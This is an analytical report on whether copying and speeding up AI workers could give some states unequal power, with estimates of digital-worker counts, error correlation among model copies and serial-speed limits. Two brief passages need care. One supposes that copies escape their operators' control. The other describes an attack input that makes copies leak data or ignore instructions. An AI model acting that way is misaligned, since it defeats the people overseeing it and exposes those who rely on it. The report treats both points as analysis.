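# Copying and speeding up AI workers as a source of unequal power between states

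## The idea and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) may alter the balance of power between states by changing how they obtain skilled labour. It takes decades to raise, educate and train an engineer or an intelligence analyst. Once an AI model has been trained, its operator can add another copy in minutes by loading a file onto more chips, and the copy starts work with everything the first learned in training.

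If such copies can do much of the work in weapons research, intelligence and industry, a state with more chips or better models than its rival could multiply its skilled workforce without recruiting anybody. It is harder to say whether the state would also become more powerful, because the copies need data, laboratories and factories to work with, somebody has to act on what they produce, and the rival can buy chips too.

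### The technical terms

A present-day AI model is an artificial neural network, a very long list of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a page of code, to calculate an output. Training is the search for good numbers: the computer tries the network on a task, compares the result with an example or a score, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers, called weights, fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, so a thief who copied the file would have the same model as its maker.

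Training neural networks with many layers is a recent method. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI that draws on interviews with senior security officials, reports that in 2006 researchers found it very difficult to train a network with more than two hidden layers. Six years later, a team at the University of Toronto trained one with eight that beat the best earlier systems at recognising images. The largest models now take more than ten billion times as much computation to train as the largest model of 2010.

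Inference means running a trained model to do work. A copy is one running session working on its own task. Language models process and produce text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and people usually measure their output in tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), while one running instance needs only a few dozen. Because the cost of training is spread over every copy, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

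Compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, is the main limit on how many copies can run. Both training a model and running it, which is called inference, use compute. Doubling inference compute doubles the number of copies and so, other things equal, doubles output. A model with *x* times less training compute can match a better one if it gets *x^c* times as much inference compute. Epoch AI therefore treats output as proportional to *I* × *T^c*, where *I* is inference compute and *T* is training compute. Its earlier work suggests that *c* is about 1, with much uncertainty. If *c* is 1, a state that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it has twice as much compute for running copies and each unit of that compute yields twice as much.

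On these assumptions, a rival with half the chips would get a quarter of the work done. It would do better if it obtained the leader's model weights, because it could then run half as many copies at equal quality. Epoch AI grants that compute can be traded between training and inference only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten, and that the calculation leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output might cause. The formula gives reason to expect that a gap in compute will produce a more than proportional gap in work done, but only up to a point, and nobody has established where that point is.

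A given stock of chips can run either many copies that answer quickly or fewer that reason for longer. Since autumn 2024, developers have let models use more compute to reason before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues report that many tasks a model fails at low effort become possible at high effort.

An AI agent is a model that an operator has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and set to carry out a task through many steps without human input at each one. An agent can take over part of an employee's job, while a chatbot helps the employee by answering questions. A digital worker is a unit of measurement, defined as the number of copies of an agent and hours of running time needed to do as much as one human worker on a given kind of task. Counting the machines in a data centre doesn't give the number of digital workers, because one copy might equal several workers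 at checking code and fall well short of one at negotiating with a supplier.

In security studies, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Pruet and colleagues give the marine chronometer as an early example. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach coasts that had been safe from them. AI models are dual-use in a strong sense, since the same weights can plan a delivery route or a supply line to a front.

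An asymmetry between states is an unequal capacity, whether or not any state intends to use it. A state could gain a large lead in AI labour by building data centres for its banks and hospitals, with no thought of its neighbours. The neighbours would still have to plan for that lead, because a government can change its intentions faster than they can build their own data centres. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of capacity. "National Inference Compute" would be the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is running. A country could score well on the first and badly on the second if private firms owned the chips and had no arrangement for lending them to the state in a crisis.

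### From emulated brains to a "country of geniuses"

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learned to write intelligent software, and pointed out that such copies would need no upbringing or schooling before they started work. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, defined the technology more carefully, as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They called the technology theoretical, and nobody has built such a model since. They did not discuss its social effects, except to say that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense". Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution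 of Superorganisms*, applied the idea to relations between states, and wrote that copied and sped-up minds might quickly make a single nation dominant in wealth and arms if other countries lacked or banned them.

Language models arrived before emulations did, and the argument is now applied to them. Its best-known phrase comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was mostly about medicine, growth and other benefits, summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fifteen months later he applied the phrase to national security in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was urging it on US policymakers. In May 2026 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified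 networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to guard the leading models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Department of Energy wants its Genesis Mission, which joins AI to the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

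That target is ambitious for a government department but much smaller than what Amodei has in mind. Under his definition, the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can work by itself for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can work separately or together. Copying and speed are only part of the definition, so a million copies of a mediocre model would not meet it.

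The numbers deserve some caution. Amodei based the "millions" on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. The 50 million in his later essay is a figure for a thought experiment, in which the reader is national security adviser to a major state when that many geniuses appear somewhere in the world. In the same passage, he puts AI at hundreds of times human speed and then gives the imaginary country of geniuses ten actions for each of ours, without explaining how he gets from one figure to the other. Amodei also runs a company that sells these models, so he knows them well and has a commercial interest in how people regard them.

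People who repeat the phrase often drop the limits Amodei attached to it. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He argues that adding intelligence will run into similar limits. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are more theories than measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, laws and habits slow change, and physics limits what is possible. An input or step that does not speed up when AI labour is added is a bottleneck. Amodei expects bottlenecks to be severe at first and to ease as AI finds ways around them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. The main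 question he leaves open is how quickly that would happen, which matters a great deal to a state hoping to profit from a lead.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Some of this is already happening. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, that some strong engineers were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that AI-written code was speeding up work on the next models. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February that AI could now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, which is close to an intelligence analyst's job. The models have improved since then. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and operators run them alone or in large teams. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, but it still needed people when Amodei wrote in January. He thought that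 models might be only one or two years away from building their successors on their own.

### The argument in five premises

The case for AI labour as a source of unequal power runs through five premises.

1. An operator can run one trained system as many workers at once.
2. The operator can run those workers faster than people.
3. The added labour yields results that matter to power, such as better weapons or a larger economy.
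4. States hold this labour unequally, and the inequality lasts.
5. The state that is ahead can turn the inequality into coercion or dominance.

Engineers can largely settle the first two premises by measurement. The others depend on laboratories, armies, markets and rival governments, and the evidence for them is much less rigorous. The argument could still work without premise 2, since the number of AI workers alone might be enough, but it needs the other four to reach dominance. If each of those four has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 40%.

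A reader may accept the early premises and reject the later ones, and where they stop matters in practice. Someone who accepts the first three but doubts the fourth expects a sudden advantage that rivals soon match. Someone who accepts the first four but doubts the fifth expects lasting inequality between states, with the weaker ones still able to defend themselves much as they can now.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert views along similar lines into three groups. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" agree that AI will do many human tasks faster and more cheaply, but deny that it will produce military technology with which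 one actor could prevail over all others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect progress as fast as the first group does, but think humans will lose control of the most capable systems. This last view reveals an unstated assumption in the five premises, that the copies do what the state running them wants. If they do not, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the state would own a very large workforce that it could not command.

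The third premise is the hardest to reconcile with present experience. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI, enough to generate several times as much text each day as all the books ever written contain. Yet they judged in February 2026 that output on this scale had not qualitatively changed the foundations of any nation's power. They suggest that the models may not have been capable enough, or that institutions may not have learned how to use them, much as early factory owners installed electric motors as a direct substitute for central mechanical power. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, favoured the second explanation when they interviewed him about armed forces, which he compared to a man who cannot eat the feast in front of him because his jaw is wired shut.

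## Copying: how many workers a stock of chips can run

Copying an AI worker means starting another session of an existing model. The new session adds labour, but it can do only what the others can. New abilities come from training another model, which takes months and a great many chips. Copying also differs from hiring, which moves a cryptographer from a bank or university to a ministry without giving the country any more cryptographers. To start a copy, the ministry only has to take chips from some other use, and it can give them back the same evening.

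An AI worker is as easy to duplicate as ordinary software, but each working copy occupies expensive chips the whole time it runs. A government can put a word processor on a million laptops for almost nothing, because the program uses very little of the capacity of machines that people already own. According to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal blog, a server with eight chips, running at half capacity, supports about 15 agents that each produce 100 tokens a second and draw about 650 watts. Ten million such agents would need 6.5 gigawatts, more than three times the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025.

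### More copies and better copies

A developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs afterwards. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many". It is the basis for the rule that output is proportional to *I* × *T^c*, since more inference compute (*I*) lets a developer run more copies and more training compute (*T*) makes each copy better.

Developers can trade compute used in training for compute used in running a model, and vice versa. They can train a small model for longer than would otherwise be economical, so that it needs less compute to run at a given quality. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. To use less compute in training, they can have a model write out its reasoning step by step, or run it many times on one problem and pick the best attempt.

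A state can trade compute for training models against compute for running them only over a limited range. If it expands both together, it stays within that range and gets more than double the output from double the chips. This extra gain ends when further training no longer improves the work. If a model already translates diplomatic cables without error, more training adds nothing, and doubling the chips only doubles the number of translations. Human economies get a similar gain, as Epoch AI points out, because a larger population does more research and finds better techniques, but they cannot copy their best researcher.

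### Counting the workers

The number of digital workers comes from one division:

*human-hours of work done per hour = tokens the chips produce per hour ÷ tokens needed for one human-hour of work*

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI, whose leading model was then GPT-5. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) for running models, or 44% of its total. Chips running models reach only a fraction of their rated speed, which Epoch AI put at 5% to 30%, so these could do around 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. A model needs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights at a time and so needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which means the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated the traffic directly, from about 4 billion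 ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each plus another 25% for software developers, and got 20 trillion tokens a day. Its combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work is less certain, because people do not work in tokens. Epoch AI tried two conversions. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has timed people on software tasks and run models on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated 7 million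 digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate already accounts for chips running around the clock, since it compares 24 hours of token output with eight hours of human work.

Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies. But the figure covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because many jobs include tasks that GPT-5 failed at no matter how many tokens it used.

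Two other estimates are easier to compare with this one when all three are expressed as human-hours of work per chip-hour. Epoch AI's numbers work out to about five. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used METR's cost data and chip rental prices to conclude that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour on tasks that models already solve, a rate of two. 01.me's figure of 15 agents on eight chips also comes to about two. The three estimates are closer than one might expect, though Epoch AI and caseymilkweed both rely on METR's software tasks and could share an error.

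Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, compared with the 1.1 million used in the earlier calculation. Scaling in proportion raises the estimate from 7 million workers to 11 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and that another year at that rate looks likely. If that happens, the same calculation gives more than 40 million workers at the end of 2026, even if the model doesn't improve.

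Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. 01.me counted only 6.8 million digital employees worldwide because it assumed 6 million similar chips. It also assumed that each employee works a 40-hour week, although chips can run for all 168 hours. With 16 million chips, two to five human-hours per chip-hour and an eight-hour human day, the world could run roughly 100 to 240 million digital workers if it used its AI chips for nothing else, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers.

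The main uncertainty is how many tokens an hour of work takes, which varies by task and which better chip data would do little to resolve. GPT-5 translates a text using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts. But agents that operate ordinary desktop programs need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, according to a study that 01.me cites. A government planning its own AI workforce would need a separate token count for each kind of work.

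### Why projections run from thousands to hundreds of millions

Estimates for future AI that matches top human experts vary even more. They usually assume that a developer trains such a system and then runs it on the same chips. If training takes 2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days, the chips must perform 2.3 × 10^22 operations a second. A common estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so the chips could run 23 million experts. If the system needs a thousand times as many operations as a brain, they could run only 23,000. Nobody knows the right multiplier, because the system does not exist yet. The brain comparison can also produce estimates that are too low. For OpenAI's chips in October 2025, it gives about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch AI's own estimate.

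In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the first AIs to match top experts may be few in number. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more compute on each task, so matching top experts may at first be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, and tripling that each year for three years would bring it to $15 million an hour. A top expert costs $300 an hour, and Greenblatt assumed that the AI would at first cost ten times as much. Because AI can work about four hours for each hour that a person works, this spending would run the equivalent of 20,000 human experts (15,000,000 ÷ 300 ÷ 10 × 4).

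This projection implied spending of $45 billion for 2026, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI's president has testified the company would spend. The gap between 20,000 and several million workers comes almost entirely from the price of an hour's work. Greenblatt assumed $3,000, while Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 can do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10. At $7.50, Greenblatt's formula gives 8 million workers. Both estimates could be right, because the lower one is for expert research and the higher one is for routine software work.

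| Estimate | Work the AI does | Human-hours per chip-hour | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tasks GPT-5 could already do | about 5 | 7 million (OpenAI) |
| caseymilkweed | Software tasks that models already solve | 2 | 8 million (world, end of 2024) |
| 01.me | Continuous office and coding work | about 2 | 6.8 million (world, early 2026) |
| Brain comparison | Whatever a brain could do with the same compute | about 0.25 | 100,000 (OpenAI, 2025) |
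| Greenblatt | Research at the level of top experts | under 0.001, at $2 per chip-hour | 20,000 (one company, about 2027) |

Greenblatt did not expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly as capable and a hundred times cheaper, so costs fell about twentyfold a year. If they fell fiftyfold a year, a budget that runs 20,000 experts could run a million within a year, and he thought the scarcity might last three months or less. caseymilkweed gives a larger fall, from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens of GPT-4-level output in under two years. These figures are for work of constant quality. At the frontier, developers spend much of the saving on making models more capable, so the number of top-quality workers per chip grows more slowly.

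The number of workers a stock of chips can run might even shrink. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's 2025 data to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. The cheapest agent cost 40 cents an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. If that pattern holds, each time AI becomes able to do longer tasks, few will at first be able to afford it in bulk.

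Ord warned that METR had only estimated the OpenAI costs, using the prices of an older, more expensive model. His method probably also overstates costs, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model solves by the length of a mid-length task. caseymilkweed quotes other METR figures in which more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. Most likely, AI labour is cheap for tasks well within a model's abilities and expensive for the hardest tasks it can do. A state that wants AI for the hardest problems in weapons research should therefore expect far fewer workers per chip than one that wants help with paperwork.

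### Two states with equal workforces

Suppose State A has ten million chips, and its model needs one chip-hour to do an hour of human work. State B has one million chips, but its model needs a tenth of a chip-hour for the same work. Both states get ten million human-hours of work every hour, so an observer who counted only chips would wrongly think A was ten times stronger.

B's advantage must come mostly from better methods or from weights that somebody else trained, because B could hardly have gained it by using more training compute. If *c* is 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency from training alone takes ten times A's training compute, and B, with a tenth of the chips, would need a hundred times as long as A. Better methods or somebody else's weights would help A just as much. If A learned B's methods, it would have a hundred million human-hours to B's ten million, and B could not respond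 quickly because it would need more chips.

The balance also changes with the quality of the work. Suppose B's model succeeds in 90% of its attempts and A's in 45%. Where success is easy to check, as when a program must pass a set of tests, A can retry its failures, and it finishes half as much work as B. The gap is wider on long projects. If a project has 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of its projects, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8%. A might close the gap by letting its model reason for longer, but if that takes ten times the compute per task, its workforce falls to a tenth of B's. Running more copies does not help A with tasks its model cannot do at any level of effort.

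### Whether a million copies are a million workers

A million copies can do the work of a million people when the jobs are separate and somebody can check the results. Each copy can rewrite a different old program, for example, and one copy's mistakes don't spoil the others' work. Copies are also easier to retrain than people, because an improved set of weights improves every copy that runs it, while a million employees each have to be taught. Epoch AI adds that copies able to learn on the job and pool the results would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

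Copies of one model are less useful when a state wants workers to catch one another's mistakes. If several human analysts read an intercepted message differently, their disagreement warns whoever is in charge. Copies of one model tend to misread the message in the same way, so disagreement is less likely to reveal the mistake.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested whether copies of a model make the same mistakes, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on hints from one another. In their version, each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Several runs of the same model read the opening of a game and inferred which convention each player used. Where the opening held some evidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three runs were all wrong in 9% of cases, compared with about 0.15% if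 their errors had been independent. By this measure, three copies were worth 1.11 independent observers.

GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, was wrong 32% of the time, but three copies of it were worth 1.64 independent observers. Opus 5.5, the stronger model, avoided most of the errors that vary from run to run but still made those that every copy makes. Extra reasoning did not help. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers.

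Mixing models from different makers helps less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. He calculated the number of independent votes as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel got 72% of the answers right, while independent judges of the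 same quality would have reached about 94%. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number of independent votes above 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2.6 here. Copies of a single model should have a higher correlation, and so a lower maximum.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. Using readings of the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of taking the readings. Two models can make the same error by coincidence as well as through a common flaw, so the accuracy of each matters at least as much as the difference between them. A state choosing a second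 model to check its first should therefore put accuracy ahead of foreign origin.

People's errors are not independent either. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three human forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independence would predict, and the figure was 39 times for people labelling small images. Some questions are hard for everybody. In Kohli's data, the human annotators still had a higher effective number of votes than the models, between 4.0 and 5.8.

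Some results are more encouraging for a mixed workforce. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the problems on a mathematics test were missed by all 17 models, but that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. Someone able to recognise the right answer could therefore have found it for every science question. Shared errors can also be useful in some jobs. If two workers are each wrong 20% of the time, a job that fails only when both are wrong will fail 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% if they are fully shared. A job that fails when either is wrong will fail 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Copies would therefore be poorly suited to staffing a network of warning stations, which fails only if every station misses the threat, but they might do well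 at engineering a missile, which fails if any essential part does.

Copies that talk to each other can lose whatever independence they had. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that agents in groups ended up with more extreme opinions than the same agents working alone, and in 53 runs every agent that took a side took the same one. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents writing code together overlooked similar security flaws. In a hiring task, one biased agent passed its bias to the rest, and the bias persisted after the experimenters removed that agent. Mixing different models did not prevent these effects.

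A technical flaw in a model becomes a strategic weakness for a state that runs many copies of it. An enemy has to bribe officials one at a time, but an input that makes one copy leak data or ignore an instruction will probably work on most other copies with the same weights. The state can also repair all the copies at once if it notices the attack, but copies of the same model may be poor at noticing what fooled the others.

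## Speed: what faster thinking gains and where it stops

An AI workforce can be fast because it works longer hours than people do, because many copies work side by side, or because each copy thinks faster.

The simplest gain comes from working longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a copy that never stops works 4.2 times as long. It would finish a twelve-week analysis in just under three weeks even if it thought no faster than the analyst. The gain is smaller where people already work in shifts. A command centre with four or five officers for each post already runs all night, so AI would save it salaries and handovers but little time.

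Adding copies increases the total amount of work done, but how soon a single result arrives depends more on serial speed, the rate at which one copy completes steps that must follow one another. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each of which takes a day at ordinary speed and needs the result of the step before. One copy working at ten times that speed finishes in a day. Ten copies at ordinary speed take ten days, because only one of them can work at a time. If they had ten unrelated one-day proofs instead, the ten copies would also finish in a day. Ten ordinary copies can therefore replace the fast one only when the work can be divided, whereas the fast copy can always replace them by doing their jobs in turn.

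Copies can get round this a little by guessing. If a step has ten possible outcomes, ten copies can each assume a different one and start the next step early. When the real outcome arrives, nine of them discard their work. Looking two steps ahead takes 100 copies and three steps takes 1,000, so guessing further ahead soon becomes impractical.

The estimates of digital workers already account for long hours and serial speed, so multiplying them by either would count the same tokens twice.

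### What limits the speed of one copy

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, along with a running record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Serial speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second.

An operator can run many copies in a batch, so that the chip reads the weights once per pass and produces a token for every copy. But the chip must also read a separate cache for each copy, so adding copies makes each pass longer and slows every copy down. To speed copies up, the operator can serve fewer of them at once, or split the model over several chips that each read their own part at the same time. Splitting helps until the chips spend too long passing intermediate results to one another. The operator can also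 use speculative decoding, in which a small module guesses the next several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro comes with an optional module of this kind, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculated how speed trades off against the number of copies. The forecast supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean imagined a specialised 2027 chip that reads 720 terabytes a second and runs a model whose 10 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes. If the operator fills the spare memory with caches, each chip serves 440 copies and reads 16 terabytes per token, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies.

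The operator could instead spread each model over ten chips and serve only ten copies at a time. Each token then requires reading 5.3 terabytes, split across the ten chips, and every copy gets 1,350 tokens a second. The same thousand chips run only 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, roughly a fifteenth. Most of the extra speed comes from the extra chips. Cutting the batch from 440 copies to ten on a single chip would only triple the speed, because the chip would still have to read all the weights. Dean also assumed that the links between chips cause no delay, so these figures overstate the speed of the ten-chip arrangement.

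### What speed costs in 2026

At standard settings, leading models produce around 50 tokens a second. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, lists 47 for OpenAI's model on its page *GPT-6 Astra*, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches 78. Epoch AI's figure for human thought comes to a little over 8 tokens a second, which makes these models roughly six to nine times faster.

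AI models do not necessarily finish work six to nine times sooner, because they may need more tokens than a person would. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, writing those tokens one after another would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. Newer models may use fewer tokens, but a high token rate alone doesn't show that an AI is quicker than an expert.

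Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. When the company introduced it for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of the usual $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For the newer Opus 5.5, fast output costs $40 per million tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists its fast mode at double the standard price. For GPT-6 Astra, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second in that mode, about 1.8 times the standard speed.

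Larger gains need different hardware. The chipmaker Cerebras builds chips the size of a silicon wafer, with the memory on the chip. By Dean's figures, one of them reads data about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 but has half as much memory, 44 gigabytes, and costs $2–3 million. At half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need a dozen of these chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a Chinese model of that size, Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median. A state with a weaker model but faster chips could therefore outperform its rival on urgent work that the weaker model can do.

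Until recently, customers who wanted such speeds usually had to accept a smaller model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed. At that rate, a million tokens take 22 minutes. The fastest models are still not always the most capable. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 are the fastest, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score highest for intelligence.

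For GPT-6.2 Astra, the Ultrafast setting costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. OpenAI also offers 40% off eligible background work to customers who can wait up to eight hours. From March, the same output will therefore cost ten times as much at Ultrafast speed as at the discounted rate. Prices are only a rough guide to what speed costs a supplier, and they don't show how much of it is available. OpenAI opened the August preview to selected customers and promised to expand it as capacity grew. A government could probably afford Ultrafast speed for a few hundred urgent jobs long before it could run a whole workforce that way.

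### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean expected a leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, using 6% of its compute. Dean assumed that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold from March 2025, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s, and that the leading company would use 15–20% of it. The company would also design its own chips for running models and devote about 10,000 of them to AI researchers. Its best model would shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human, because the AI researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Dean said the estimates of chip supply were relatively independent of the scenario, while those for copies and speed depended far more on its rapid progress.

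The detailed projection is lower than the headline figure, at 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. If 500 words a second is 50 times human speed, as in the headline figure, 430 tokens a second is about 32 times human speed. The company in the scenario could run more copies but does not, because it already has plenty of research labour and would have to take chips from experiments, which use 35% of its compute.

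AI Futures Project has since revised the scenario's timing. In February, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although compute had grown mostly on schedule. The group's forecasts had moved later during 2025 but then moved earlier again. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the scenario's figures for December 2027 would arrive in about November 2028.

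The August update also made very fast progress after that point less likely. The forecasting model now allows for the time needed to retrain an AI before it can benefit from a new method. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually everything, to allow for serial steps the model might have missed.

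The forecast's speed figure seems more likely to hold than its number of copies. GPT-5.6 Sol already runs at 750 tokens a second, faster than the projected 430, though only for a few customers, and it is well short of superintelligence. The projected number of copies still depends on the leading company designing and building its own chips and shrinking its best model fivefold.

### Amdahl's law

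In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts to set the pace. If a share *f* of the original time stays fixed and everything else goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

*1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)*

A weapons project might take 100 days, with 20 spent on physical tests and 80 on thinking. If AI thinks 50 times faster than the staff did, the thinking takes 1.6 days, the tests still take 20, and the whole project takes 21.6. That is about 4.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than five times faster.

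| Share of time that stays fixed | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If faster thinking can't shorten half the time a project takes, a state with AI 50 times faster than people finishes only slightly sooner than a rival whose AI is five times faster. The faster state would gain more by using its chips to run more copies, or by spending money on test ranges.

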